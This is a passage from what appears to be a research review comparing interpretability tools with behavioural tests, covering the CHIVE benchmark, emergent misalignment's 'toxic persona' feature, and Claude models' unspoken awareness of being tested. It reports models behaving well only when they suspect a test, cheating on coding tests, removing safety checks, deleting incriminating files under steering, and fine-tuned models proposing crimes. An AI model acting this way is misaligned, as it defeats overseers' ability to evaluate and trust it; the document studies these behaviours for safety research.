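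In one case, Google's Gemma 3 27B explained code containing a function called `randomNum(max, min)`. The function multiplies a random fraction by `max`, rounds down and adds `min`, so with inputs of 10 and 2 it returns numbers from 2 to 11. In 26 of 30 responses, Gemma described the range as if `max` were the upper limit. The investigator showed with prompts alone that the input names caused this error. Renaming the inputs `a` and `b` reduced it to 1 of 30 responses, while the names `upper` and `lower` produced it in about 57%. With the original names, it still appeared in 73% of responses when a comment explained what the inputs did.

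CHIVE can also reveal that a model's own explanation is false. A version of Qwen3-8B that reasons in writing had to choose two programmes from a list of 14 and write a story about them. It always chose *Phineas and Ferb*, which its written reasoning described as a big hit. When the investigator moved the programme from the top of the list to the bottom, the model chose it in only 4 of 30 responses, so the programme's position mattered far more than its fame.

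### Transcript readers with and without internal tools

Karvonen and colleagues turned these experiments into a test of internal tools. A predictor, usually Claude Opus 4.8, read the original conversation and a description of a proposed edit, and estimated the probability that the edit would change the behaviour's rate by at least 30 percentage points. The researchers used only edits that had changed the rate by at least 50 points or by no more than 15, so that the correct answers were clear.

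Some predictors saw only the transcript. Others could also make up to five calls to an activation oracle, a natural-language autoencoder (NLA) or an SAE. None could run the edit itself. The scores below are for 1,294 claims about Gemma. Each is an AUROC, the chance that a predictor rated a randomly chosen true claim above a randomly chosen false one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

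| Available to the predictor | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.819 | 0.793 | 0.814 |
| Transcript and activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.784 | 0.810 |
| Transcript and NLA | 0.812 | 0.654 | 0.808 |
| Transcript and SAE | 0.809 | 0.746 | 0.812 |

No tool beat reading the transcript, and two made Gemini perform considerably worse. The researchers allowed more tool calls, showed more of the activations, and had Claude Fable 5 tune the prompts and settings overnight, but none of this helped. The result was the same for Qwen3-8B, with or without written reasoning.

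The predictors did use the tools, and sometimes benefited. In one case, Gemma had wrongly explained a fragment of code as a trick to stop a compiler from optimising it. The NLA's output suggested that Gemma had memorised this explanation, so the predictor correctly judged whether the error would persist if the surrounding code were removed. But in another case, Gemma had copied a streamer's name from a default setting elsewhere in the prompt. The NLA's output described lists of famous streamers, so the predictor decided that the default setting was irrelevant and got the answer wrong.

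The main problem was that the tools described the edited feature of the prompt and the resulting behaviour but not the connection between them. The researchers examined the NLA's output for 479 edits that had changed the model's behaviour and found the cause stated explicitly for only three. Vaguer clues were common, but adding them to the transcript reader's predictions raised the score by just 0.001. The problem was much the same in Pando, where most tools showed what the model represented rather than what it used.

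However, CHIVE did not test gradient-based methods, the only ones that helped in Pando. Its three tools all read activations. CHIVE excluded methods that alter the prompt or the activations, because using them would come close to running the experiment whose result the predictor was supposed to predict. It is unclear whether this rule should exclude gradients, which leave the model unchanged but estimate what a small change would do. That estimate is probably why they helped in Pando, and they might also have helped in CHIVE.

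Karvonen and colleagues think the same kinds of tools did better on planted secrets because narrow training leaves traces in the activations. When a behaviour arises naturally, its cause is often a particular phrase or name in the prompt, which anyone reading the transcript can see.

### Does the test favour outside methods?

The researchers' main reason for caution is that they got their correct answers by sampling the model, so anyone able to send it prompts could run the edits instead of predicting their effects. The transcript readers didn't have these answers, because they couldn't run the edits either. But CHIVE can include only behaviours that change when someone edits the prompt, so it favours outside methods by construction.

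The researchers also filtered out claims with vague or tangled causes, which might have removed the cases where internal tools are most useful. But when they restored all 4,433 claims about Gemma, the tools still gave no benefit.

In a comment on the forum version, *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments*, one of the authors describes two situations where internal tools would be more likely to help. A model might behave well only because it suspects a test without saying so, and it can be very hard to write a convincing scenario in which the model could do serious harm. Or a model might knowingly give an answer whose flaws are too subtle for people to notice. Even so, the author had thought the tools might help in CHIVE, for example by showing that a programme's position in a list was unusually prominent in the model's activations, and therefore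 counted the result as evidence against them.

That seems a fair reading, because when nobody can check a tool's output, people have to judge how far to trust it by its record on questions they can check. In a shorter post also titled *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) accept that the behaviours in developers' system cards (safety reports on new models) tend to be more sophisticated than those in CHIVE. A model might represent a plan to fool a grader more distinctly than a confusion about variable names. They still conclude that causal claims based on these tools are only suggestive.

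Defenders can reply that the tools' real use is to suggest hypotheses, which people then test in other ways. Karvonen and colleagues examined this using four cases in which an NLA had reportedly revealed the cause of a behaviour. In one, a model answered an English prompt in Russian because its training data contained prompts that someone had translated into English without translating the responses. The researchers described each behaviour, but not its cause, to two Claude models trained before the cases were published. For every case, each model included the correct cause among its first three guesses in at least 6 of 10 attempts.

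This weakens the claim that people needed an NLA to think of these causes. But the researchers already knew the causes when they wrote the descriptions, and a judge who also knew them picked out the matching guesses. An investigator who didn't know the cause would have had to test each guess. In the Russian case, this would have meant searching the training data, which few outsiders could do. The experiment also began with known behaviours, so it has little bearing on whether internal tools can help find new ones.

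### Training a model to explain itself better

If a model's explanations are unreliable, developers could train it to give better ones. Karvonen and colleagues trained two Qwen models on the results of CHIVE's experiments to predict whether an edit would change their own behaviour. On new cases, both scored within 0.03 of Claude Opus 4.8, which read the same transcripts.

A model that predicts itself well might be using privileged access, meaning information about its internal state that outsiders lack. To test this, Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B on the same data about Qwen, then trained both on the same data about Llama. Neither model predicted its own behaviour better than the other model did. Both had apparently just learned the target model's tendencies from the examples.

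*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) reports the opposite result. The researchers gave Qwen3.6-27B a new "observer" role alongside the usual user and assistant. The observer shares the assistant's weights, reads the same conversation and answers questions about the assistant in the third person. The researchers trained it on questions whose answers they could check against the assistant's behaviour, then tested whether it could detect problems such as flattery, lying and cheating on coding tasks.

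| Method | Average AUROC over five tests |
|---|---|
| Observer | 0.907 |
| A separate model reading the transcript | 0.828 |
| Activation oracle | 0.796 |
| Asking the assistant directly | 0.776 |
| Two larger models given the observer's training data | 0.684 and 0.647 |

The paper takes the large gap between the observer and the two larger models as evidence of privileged access. But those models also did much worse than a separate model that had no such training, so the data or the training method may have suited them badly. The researchers tested only one assistant, and one of the five test sets had just 40 examples. When the observer reasoned in writing before answering, it did no better than a separate model that also reasoned first.

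The observer is also hard to classify as black-box or white-box. Building it requires changing the model's weights, but afterwards a tester only asks questions and reads the answers. The activation oracle, a separate tool that interprets the model's activations, again did worse than a model that read only the transcript.

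## Was the persona behind emergent misalignment visible without its internal feature?

Most of the behaviours in CHIVE had causes that people could find by editing the prompt. Emergent misalignment is harder to explain from outside, because its cause lies in training data that seems unrelated to the behaviour. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests that the assistant answered with insecure code, without warning the user. The model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations that weren't about code. On 18 June 2025, OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* reported that a "misaligned persona" feature inside the model controlled this behaviour.

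### The behaviour came first

Betley and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment without interpretability, by asking the fine-tuned model questions and reading its answers. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports their rates of misaligned answers as 20% on eight selected questions and 6% on a wider set of 48 that they had chosen in advance.

As a control, "Emergent Misalignment" trained a model on nearly the same vulnerable code but had the user request it for a security course, and most of the broad misalignment disappeared. Since the code had hardly changed, the model was presumably learning from what each conversation implied about the assistant's intentions, which is already close to a persona explanation.

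The educational-code control now looks less clear-cut. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-4.1 trained on the educational version misbehaves when test prompts contain cues from its training. In Nadaf's experiments on a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, training on educational code produced 4.5% to 8.0% misaligned answers, compared with 1.8% to 5.2% for plain insecure code, the reverse of the original result.

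### How OpenAI found the feature

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) showed that training a model on bad advice about health, law, money or cars has the same effect as training it on insecure code. When they asked a model trained on bad car-maintenance advice for ways to make money quickly, it suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. They measured misalignment with 44 prompts, using GPT-4o to grade each answer from 1 to 5 for malice, and counted a 4 or 5 as misaligned.

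To see what had changed inside the model, they used an SAE with 2.1 million features, which they had trained on activations from the base version of GPT-4o. They ran the 44 prompts through the chat model before and after fine-tuning and measured how much each feature's average activation had changed. They averaged these changes over nine misaligned models and kept the 1,000 features whose activations had risen most. Then they steered the ordinary GPT-4o with each one, took the 40 that caused the most misalignment, and adjusted the steering strength so that no more than 10% of the answers were incoherent. This left ten features that made the ordinary model misbehave when added and made misaligned models behave better when subtracted.

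The researchers call the most powerful of the ten features #10 because it ranked tenth by increase in activation. None of the nine ranked above it made the final list. The ranking alone would not have singled out #10, so the researchers also needed steering and a grader already set up to recognize misalignment.

The researchers named the feature the "toxic persona" after reading the texts that activated it most. In web text, these were mostly quotations from morally questionable characters. In chat logs, they included many jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get a model to ignore its safety training. The feature responded most to jailbreaks that ask the model to play an unscrupulous character. It distinguished these from ordinary requests with an AUROC of 0.96, and from other jailbreaks with an AUROC of 0.93.

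When researchers steered GPT-4o towards the feature and offered it one wish, it asked for unlimited control over everyone's lives. Steering also suggested why training strengthens the feature. Training on bad advice rewards changes that make that advice more probable, and adding the feature to the ordinary model made the answers in every bad-advice dataset more probable.

Describing the misalignment as a single toxic persona is a simplification, though. Several of the other nine features respond to sarcasm or satire. Steering with feature #10 produced more illegal suggestions but no more factual errors, and no single feature reproduced the mix of faults in any of the fine-tuned models.

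The result has held up in other models. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison on four open-weight models and found that fine-tuning strengthened features for jailbreak personas, sarcasm, deception and manipulation. Steering with single features produced misalignment rates of up to 62%, and steering in the opposite direction returned misaligned models almost to normal.

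### Outside routes to the same idea

The idea that a model's character governs its behaviour predates the discovery of the feature. Wang and colleagues cite two studies from 2023 in which researchers weakened a model's safety by giving the assistant a different persona in the system message. They also cite a 2024 study in which Joshi and colleagues found that fine-tuning a model on one set of facts could make it more truthful about unrelated ones. Joshi and colleagues suggested that the model had moved towards a "truthful" persona. Emergent misalignment looks like the same effect, except that the model moves towards a misaligned persona.

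The most direct outside evidence appeared in OpenAI's June 2025 paper. Wang and colleagues took a version of the reasoning model o3-mini that had no safety training and rewarded it for writing insecure code. When they asked for its opinion of men and women, its chain of thought mentioned answering as a "bad boy persona". Other misaligned models mentioned "AntiGPT", "DAN" (a well-known jailbreak character) or an "edgy persona", whereas the original o3-mini often referred to its role as ChatGPT. Anyone who could read this reasoning would probably have thought of a persona. But the team that read it also found the internal feature, so this wasn't an independent discovery. According to Wang and colleagues, concurrent work by Chua and colleagues reported that a chain of thought can sometimes reveal emergent misalignment.

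Asking models about themselves is less reliable. By 2025, several studies had shown that a model fine-tuned on examples of a behaviour can sometimes describe that behaviour. Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko tested whether this holds for emergent misalignment in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (April 2026). They fine-tuned a Qwen model on six kinds of bad data, gave it descriptions of an aligned and a misaligned AI, and asked which one it resembled.

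Models trained on bad medical, financial or sports advice chose the misaligned AI in 96% to 100% of trials. Those trained on insecure code, bad security advice or bad legal advice chose the aligned AI every time, although they gave at least one harmful answer in ten tries on 65% to 97% of the test questions. Self-description would therefore have failed on insecure code, the dataset that made the effect famous. Finer questions did reveal a difference, as the three models that chose the aligned AI rated themselves 0.28 to 0.41 on a scale where 1 means fully misaligned, compared with 0.04 for the original Qwen.

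Persona prompts offer a more controlled test. If fine-tuning makes a model behave like a certain character, telling the original model to be that character should have similar effects. In July 2026, Nadaf used such prompts to find where in the network to look. He had a model read the same answer twice, once with a system prompt describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once with one describing the speaker as cautious. From the difference in activations, he extracted a small set of directions before any fine-tuning. Removing them throughout training on bad data reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to 0%, and adding them to the original model raised misaligned answers to as much as 45.4%.

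Removing random directions instead had no effect, so fine-tuning relies on the directions found using persona prompts. But removing those directions also stopped the model from learning the narrow fault, so the experiment doesn't show that they are specific to the broad misbehaviour.

Prompts during training can also suppress the behaviour. In inoculation prompting, developers add an instruction to the bad examples that permits the fault, such as a statement that cheating on coding tasks is allowed. Dubiński and colleagues confirmed in April 2026 that this removes misalignment on standard questions, but the misalignment returned when a test prompt resembled the added instruction, even if the prompt meant the opposite. They think models learn "conditional personas" that depend on cues in the prompt. But a prompt with the opposite meaning should produce a better persona, so the model may partly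 be responding to the wording.

Other outside tests also complicate the persona explanation. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (May 2026) has models answer questionnaires as different characters. It raises the possibility that harmful fine-tuning also damages a model's ability to keep those characters distinct.

Someone reading the fine-tuning data could see that the code is insecure but could not see the persona, because the data contains no villains. Vetter and colleagues traced the persona features to web pages about villainous characters and domination, but they needed the features to know which pages to retrieve.

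People could have thought of the persona explanation without the sparse autoencoder, and much of the evidence for it was already available from outside the model. OpenAI's study of the model's internals added evidence about how the misbehaviour arises. It showed that a representation the model had before fine-tuning can switch the misbehaviour on and off. Reading the model's chain of thought could not have established this, because a model can mention a persona that has no effect on its answer.

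### Did the feature give an earlier warning?

The strongest argument for looking inside comes from OpenAI's experiments with mixed data. Wang and colleagues kept the training set at 6,000 examples and varied the share of bad ones. Misalignment appeared at 25% bad data for health advice, but the model trained on code was only mildly misaligned at 75%. For both, the toxic persona feature was already substantially more active at 5% bad data, when the misalignment score was still 0%.

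A model that scores 0% may still sometimes give misaligned answers. If it gives one answer to each of 44 prompts and none is misaligned, its true rate could be as high as 6.6% at the 95% confidence level. With 100 answers to each prompt, the limit falls below 0.07%. The score also depends on the grader. OpenAI's was stricter than the original one, and *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites evidence that changing the judge or threshold substantially changes the misalignment rate for the same answers.

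Asking different questions would probably have helped more than collecting additional answers to the same ones. Dubiński and colleagues trained a model on insecure code mixed with ordinary, harmless chat, then gave it the standard test of eight questions. They also asked the same questions with a system prompt telling the model to write its answer inside a Python template, which made the questions look like the training data.

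| Insecure code in the mix | Model | Standard questions | With the Python template |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | GPT-4o | below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| 20% | GPT-4.1 | below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| 90% | GPT-4o | below 0.4% | 25.0% |
| 90% | GPT-4.1 | below 2.1% | 43.3% |

For GPT-4o trained on a mix with 20% insecure code, a tester using the template would need about 12 answers for a 95% chance of seeing at least one misaligned answer. With the standard questions, the tester would need at least 748. Models trained on a mix with only 5% insecure code, the same share at which the activation of OpenAI's feature rose, also misbehaved when asked to format their answers as Python strings.

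OpenAI's experiment differs slightly because it diluted the insecure code with secure code. Anything that looked like code was therefore not a sign of bad behaviour, as it was in Dubiński and colleagues' mix, so the template might have worked less well. A tester must also think of the right cue. Models trained on a mix of normal recipes and poisonous fish recipes behaved well on general questions, but one gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time to someone who was bored on a fishing trip. The toxic persona feature rose on ordinary questions with no such cue, which is an advantage when nobody knows what is wrong with the data.

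An obvious alternative is to test for the narrow fault itself. When Wang and colleagues used a wider set of 179 prompts, the score for vulnerable code was the first to rise above that of a model trained on secure code. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports a similar order in models tested every five training steps. On average, the models had acquired 93% of their skill at writing insecure code before any broad misalignment appeared. A developer who asked for code would have had plenty of warning that something was wrong, but not that the model would soon become broadly misaligned.

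Output probabilities can reveal changes that are too small to appear in sampled answers. Nadaf paired a misaligned answer $a_i^+$ to each question $q_i$ with an aligned one $a_i^-$ and measured

$$M = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\log p(a_i^{+}\mid q_i) - \log p(a_i^{-}\mid q_i)\right]$$

Suppose fine-tuning raises the probability of a particular malicious answer from one in a billion to one in ten million. The answer would still almost never appear in a sample, but the natural log of its probability would rise by 4.6. This measure can raise false alarms, since $M$ also rose on average in models trained on the educational code.

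Wang and colleagues had also selected the feature using models that they knew were misaligned. When they later repeated the ranking with only the fine-tuning data, without the 44 prompts, feature #10 came 58th. An investigator reading down that list might have noticed it among the sarcasm features at 45th, 47th and 73rd, but would still have had to decide that it mattered. The researchers call this a relatively easy audit because they knew the behaviour in advance and could reproduce it readily.

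The feature, #10, was more active in GPT-4o models trained to cheat on coding tests than in honest models, even though the cheating models scored 0% on the 44 prompts. Other behavioural tests also exposed the cheating models, which were more likely to make up facts, claim knowledge they could only have got from tools they lacked, and remove safety checks. But the feature showed little activity in models trained on some human-written datasets, although sampling revealed that these models gave misaligned answers, which were often slightly incoherent as well. OpenAI thinks this is a separate effect.

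The feature gave an earlier warning than one standard test, but no comparison shows that it would have outperformed a good set of behavioural tests. A developer who knew the training data included code could probably have detected the misalignment almost as early with a dozen well-chosen prompts.

### Later monitors and persona vectors

Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) turned the early warning into a practical tool in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*. At regular points in training, they measured how a model's activations moved along seven directions, such as honesty and power-seeking, and they trained a monitor to predict the misalignment rate from these movements. On datasets it had not seen, the monitor missed 1.8% of dangerous checkpoints and wrongly flagged 2.0% of safe ones. In 20 of 24 dangerous runs, it gave a warning by the time behaviour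 crossed the danger threshold.

That threshold was a misalignment rate of 6%, so an alarm "before" it could still come after some visible misbehaviour. At a true rate of 3%, 99 sampled answers give a 95% chance of seeing at least one misaligned answer. The monitor's main advantage is that it needs only the activations on 115 neutral prompts, with no answers to generate or grade. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) went further and used activations recorded before fine-tuning to predict alignment scores after it, though they took those activations from the evaluation questions themselves.

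Internal signals don't always track behaviour this well. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) repeatedly trained a model on bad financial advice and then on good advice. The model seemed to recover after just 40 good examples and to resist further corruption, but both effects largely disappeared once the researchers made the good answers as short as the bad ones. Sudden changes in the fine-tuned weights, which earlier work had linked to the onset of misalignment, did not consistently match the model's behaviour. The researchers did not test the toxic persona feature.

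In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic introduced persona vectors, which are directions for traits such as "evil" found by contrasting a model's activations. Researchers use them to monitor a model's character during training and to screen the data beforehand. The strongest claim for them is that they flagged harmful training data that a language-model judge had missed. How far this counts against outside methods depends on what the judge was asked to look for. One of OpenAI's subtly wrong answers recommends a daily aspirin before the sauna to prevent nosebleeds. A judge looking for malice might miss this, but one asked to check the medicine should catch it, because aspirin makes bleeding worse.

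Screening with persona vectors also requires choosing the traits beforehand. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) used eight persona vectors to compare two kinds of text that teach a model false facts. Only the sycophancy vector separated the two kinds for every fact, and the researchers could not tell whether it was detecting misalignment or writing style. They conclude that the method cannot flag a problem nobody has anticipated. Outputs may provide some of the same information with less work. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) describes a screen that uses only a model's ordinary answers to predict whether steering would noticeably strengthen a trait. It agreed with full steering experiments on 92.5% of traits in one model and 88.5% in another.

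For a dataset like OpenAI's, even reading examples at random would have worked quite well. If 5% of the data is bad, someone who reads 59 of the 6,000 examples has a 95% chance of finding at least one bad one, provided they know enough about security or medicine to recognise it.

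## Were test awareness and the motives for misbehaviour found by looking inside?

With emergent misalignment, people saw bad behaviour and then looked for its cause. Test awareness can keep bad behaviour from appearing. If a model behaves better because it recognises a test, its developers see a good score and may have no reason to look further. Anthropic's work on test awareness is one of the best-known practical uses of interpretability, but people first noticed the problem in what models wrote.

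### The first evidence was in the transcripts

Claude Sonnet 4.5's recognition of tests could be seen in what it wrote, without reading its activations. In 2025 Anthropic gave the model 100 invented scenarios, known as honeypots, in which it worked as an agent and had a chance to do something wrong, such as deleting evidence against itself. According to Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, the model wrote that it seemed to be in a test in over 80% of the scenarios and misbehaved in none of the scenarios. Fortune (2025) reported that Apollo Research, an outside organisation that also tested the model, could not rule out that test awareness partly explained its low rates of deception.

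Remarks like these were enough to make Anthropic distrust some of its own results. It chose not to publish Claude Haiku 4.5's full results on three families of scenarios meant to tempt a model into blackmail, attempted murder or framing someone for financial crimes. According to Anthropic's explanation, quoted by Simon Willison, the model had often written that it was in a test, and the scenarios were so alike that Anthropic expected it had recognised the others without saying so. Anthropic therefore inferred this unstated awareness from what the model had written in other cases.

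Researchers also use questionnaires, in which they show a model a transcript and ask whether it comes from a test. A good score shows that the model can tell tests from real use when asked, but not that it was making that distinction while it worked. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that a follow-up question lets a model combine clues it hadn't combined before, and that the method depends on the model answering honestly.

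Before Anthropic looked inside Sonnet 4.5, transcripts had already shown that the model recognised tests, but not how often it did so without saying so, or whether its good behaviour depended on recognising them.

### What happened when Anthropic suppressed the awareness

Anthropic's researchers trained an SAE on a middle layer of Sonnet 4.5 and looked for features that were more active on the misbehaviour tests in the finished model than in an early version. They singled out four, which they labelled "fake or suspicious content", "fictional content and entities", "machine-generated text" and "rationalism and AI safety". On the honeypots, they measured the features only while the model read the prompt, so the increase could not have come from the model's own remarks about tests.

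The lists of features were messier than this selection suggests. The "fake or suspicious content" feature ranked first for the honeypots and for research-sabotage scenarios, but a feature for sexual role-play ranked first for the financial-crime scenarios. The honeypot list also included features for word fragments and for colons in structured data. Someone had to pick out the features that mattered, and the researchers already knew from the transcripts that the model increasingly called these scenarios tests.

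They then collected ten more directions. Six were SAE features, including one for living in a simulation and one for tests sent by fate or God. The other four came from pairs of contrasting prompts. For example, they took the model's activations at the end of "The following is a fictional scenario" and subtracted those at the end of "The following is a real scenario". They steered the model away from these directions and counted how often it misbehaved.

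| Scenarios | Unsteered responses that mention a test | Misbehaviour, unsteered | Highest misbehaviour with awareness suppressed | Misbehaviour of the older Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypots | over 80% | 0% | 8–9% | about 11% |
| Research sabotage | 100% | 0% | a few percent | over 40% |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% | not given |

On the honeypots, steering with each direction reduced remarks about tests, but most directions raised misbehaviour to only 1–5% or did not raise it. As a control, the researchers steered with ten random SAE features, which reduced the remarks less and produced no misbehaviour, so disturbing the model strongly doesn't by itself explain the effect.

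This control is weaker for the vectors from contrasting prompts than for the SAE features. The researchers gave the random features the same strength as the other SAE features, but didn't standardise the strength of the vectors from the prompt pairs. Google DeepMind singles out a vector from one such pair as the best method in the exercise. Random features also can't rule out that a vector mixes test awareness with a tendency to behave well. Anthropic admits that it can't rule this out either, but considers it less likely because the prompts don't mention good or bad conduct.

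One scenario gives the clearest evidence of something that didn't appear in the transcript. The model worked for a company, had been giving the company's techniques to students, and learned that a scan might expose this. Normally it refused to delete the incriminating files, and its refusal didn't mention a test. When the researchers suppressed the model's internal direction for being tested, it did its routine work and then deleted the files. This suggests that unspoken awareness of being tested had contributed to the refusal. But the model also deleted the files without reasoning about whether it should, which is unusual for it, and Anthropic acknowledges that the suppression may simply have made it reason less well.

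Anthropic's results support a weaker conclusion than the one Google DeepMind draws in retelling the case. DeepMind writes that the tests had been measuring test awareness instead of alignment, and that the model deliberately chose the most ethical action in order to pass. But even when steered with the most effective vector, Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved less than Sonnet 4. The steered model mostly complied with harmful instructions rather than pursuing aims of its own, and the researchers found no sign of an intent to deceive. They suspect that recognising a test may just remind the model of its principles.

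Natural variation in the model's behaviour also points to a modest effect. Anthropic took 1,000 responses from the early version, which misbehaved more often, and checked whether the four features predicted which ones would be bad. Among responses that didn't mention a test, the features predicted this only slightly better than chance.

The blogger thezvi, an outsider, reached a similar conclusion in *Claude Sonnet 4.5* by reading the published results. thezvi argued that test awareness couldn't be the main explanation because the model had also improved on tests that gave it no context and could just as easily have come from a real user. This argument didn't show how large the effect of test awareness was. Anthropic's steering experiment measured it, but only for the scenarios and vectors it tried.

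The most obvious outside comparison would be to write "The following is a real scenario" in the prompt instead of subtracting activations. Anthropic's account of the steering experiments doesn't include this comparison. It might not have worked, since people seldom say that their emails are real and a model could well take the statement as a clue that it is being tested. But without the comparison, we can't say how much of the 8–9% the added sentence would have revealed.

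### Silent awareness in the output probabilities

Anthropic's own system card contains another route to silent awareness, and it doesn't use activations. In logit diff amplification, the researchers compare the raw scores (logits) that two models give each possible next token and exaggerate the difference:

$$\ell_{\text{amplified}} = \ell_{\text{new}} + \alpha\,(\ell_{\text{new}} - \ell_{\text{old}})$$

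Here $\ell_{\text{new}}$ and $\ell_{\text{old}}$ are the scores from the newer and older models. Setting $\alpha = 0$ gives the newer model, and setting $\alpha = 1$ counts the change between the two models twice. Suppose the odds of beginning a remark about testing are 1 to 1,000 for the older model and 20 to 1,000 for the newer one, a twentyfold increase. Amplification with $\alpha = 1$ multiplies the odds by 20 again, to 400 to 1,000, so the remark appears about 29% of the time instead of about 2%.

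Amplifying the difference between Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5 produced more remarks about tests, often earlier in the transcript. In one scenario, Sonnet 4.5 analysed a decision about its own future without mentioning a test, while the amplified version wrote that the scenario looked designed to pressure it. Anthropic took such cases as a hint that Sonnet 4.5 represents the situation as a test even when it is unlikely to mention one.

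An ordinary customer couldn't do this, because it takes the full scores of two models. But the evidence comes from outputs, and it points to the same silent awareness as the steering experiment. It shows less clearly what the awareness does, because the amplified model also exaggerates everything else that changed. For example, the model became blunter and sometimes began by offering the user a "reality check".

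### How often do newer models recognise tests silently?

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a natural-language autoencoder (NLA) to estimate test awareness in Claude Opus 4.6. They collected transcripts from seven alignment tests and nine capability tests, picked 50 random tokens from each response, and had the NLA describe the activations at those tokens. They counted a transcript as showing test awareness if a grader found a reference to a test in any of the 50 descriptions.

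By this measure, the rate of test awareness was above 5% on 10 of the 16 tests. On seven of those ten, the model never mentioned a test in its output. Anthropic reports a rate of 16% on a test of whether the model would do something destructive while coding, though the model never said it was being tested. The rate was 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, and under 1% on real conversations from users who had agreed to let Anthropic train on them.

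These figures are useful for comparing tests, but they don't show how strongly the model believed anything. A transcript counts as aware if even one of its 50 descriptions is positive, so the rate is very sensitive to errors. If each description had an independent 1-in-1,000 chance of a false alarm, about 5% of transcripts would count as aware. To estimate the background rate, the researchers used 50 real coding sessions. Two counted as aware, and both were conversations about designing tests. With so few sessions, the true rate could plausibly be from 0.5% to 14%.

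The measure can also miss awareness that the model states in its response. In the blackmail test, where an engineer who is having an affair plans to replace the model, reading the transcript revealed more test awareness than the NLA did. The model's remarks about being tested took up a small part of a very long response, and the sample of 50 random tokens mostly missed them.

Even when the model didn't say it was being tested, the prompt often made it clear. Some NLA descriptions mentioned the format of a SWE-bench task or an exam question, which anyone familiar with those benchmarks would also recognise from the prompt. Reading the prompt can't show whether the model noticed, which is what the NLA is for. An obvious and easier alternative is to ask the model afterwards whether it had been in a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that this might also work and give reasons for preferring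 the NLA, but they publish no comparison.

Later system cards also report test awareness. Anthropic's card for Claude Sonnet 5 says the model voiced this awareness considerably more than earlier models did and had internal representations that largely distinguish tests from real use, but Anthropic has seen only modest effects on behaviour. Anthropic reports significant rates of test awareness and of reasoning about grading in Claude Mythos 5, and notes that the model doesn't always express them. A third party's notes on an earlier model, *Claude Mythos Preview*, give a rate of about 29%. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, reports no new concerning alignment properties.

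Outside readers disagree about how reassuring this is. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a forum post, argues that Anthropic underestimates test awareness and that reading a model's reasoning misses anything the model doesn't write down. Suppressing test awareness in Opus 4.6 made it somewhat more willing to cooperate with misuse and harmful system prompts, and changed little else. Anthropic suggested that wondering whether it is being tested might be part of how the model spots misuse, in which case it would also wonder this when dealing with a real criminal. The blogger thezvi replied in *Claude Opus 4.6* that this explanation shouldn't be very hard to test.

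### Making the test more realistic

The main outside approach is to remove clues that the model is being tested. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude rewrite the prompts of eleven tests to resemble real requests. For example, a multiple-choice question about an unknown compound became a message from someone who had just made it in the lab and wanted help with the results. Awareness, as measured by the NLA, stayed the same or fell on all eleven tests, though several of the differences were within the margin of error.

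The researchers rewrote the scenario to check the NLA, but comparing a model's behaviour on the two versions could itself be a test. If the model misbehaves more when the scenario is more believable, its developers have learned what they most need to know, whether or not anyone can read its activations. This test would require behavioural results for both versions, but the published comparison covers only the NLA's readings. The rewriting also left the system prompts unchanged, so the scenario still contained some clues that it was a test.

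In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams compared how models behaved in prompts that looked like tests and prompts that looked like real use. They trained the models to add type hints (notes in Python code about what kind of data a variable holds) more often in the test-like prompts. They then resampled the models' reasoning until no detectable mention of a test remained. The models still used type hints more in the test-like prompts, with a gap of 7.0% in the main model and 65.3% in a smaller one.

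So a tester can detect from outputs alone that a model reacts to tests without saying so, if the tester has matched prompts and a behaviour to count. Type hints are easy to count, and the researchers had planted the difference themselves. It is much harder to write two equally serious opportunities for sabotage, only one of which looks real.

Developers can also test a model on prompts from real work. According to the notes on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic reran a week of prompts from its staff's coding sessions before using the model more widely inside the company. Such prompts have none of the artificial details of an invented scenario, but they are unlikely to give the model an opportunity for blackmail. Google DeepMind expects more realistic tests to help for a while, then fail as models learn to recognise them as tests. It values steering because steering has different weaknesses.

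Anthropic has also used both inside and outside methods on the same question. The table of contents of its system card for Claude Opus 4.5 lists experiments that suppressed test awareness next to experiments in which Anthropic had the model write as someone other than the assistant. The second kind doesn't require access to the model's activations and resembles the persona sampling that worked so well on planted secrets.

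People first learned about test awareness by reading models' reasoning, but this method may be getting less useful. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that the reasoning of its GPT-6 Astra model is harder to monitor. Anthropic found that the reasoning of Mythos 5 was somewhat denser than that of earlier models, with more jargon. When readers can't pick out remarks about a test, internal readings and comparisons of behaviour become more valuable.

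### Did the models know that they were breaking the rules?

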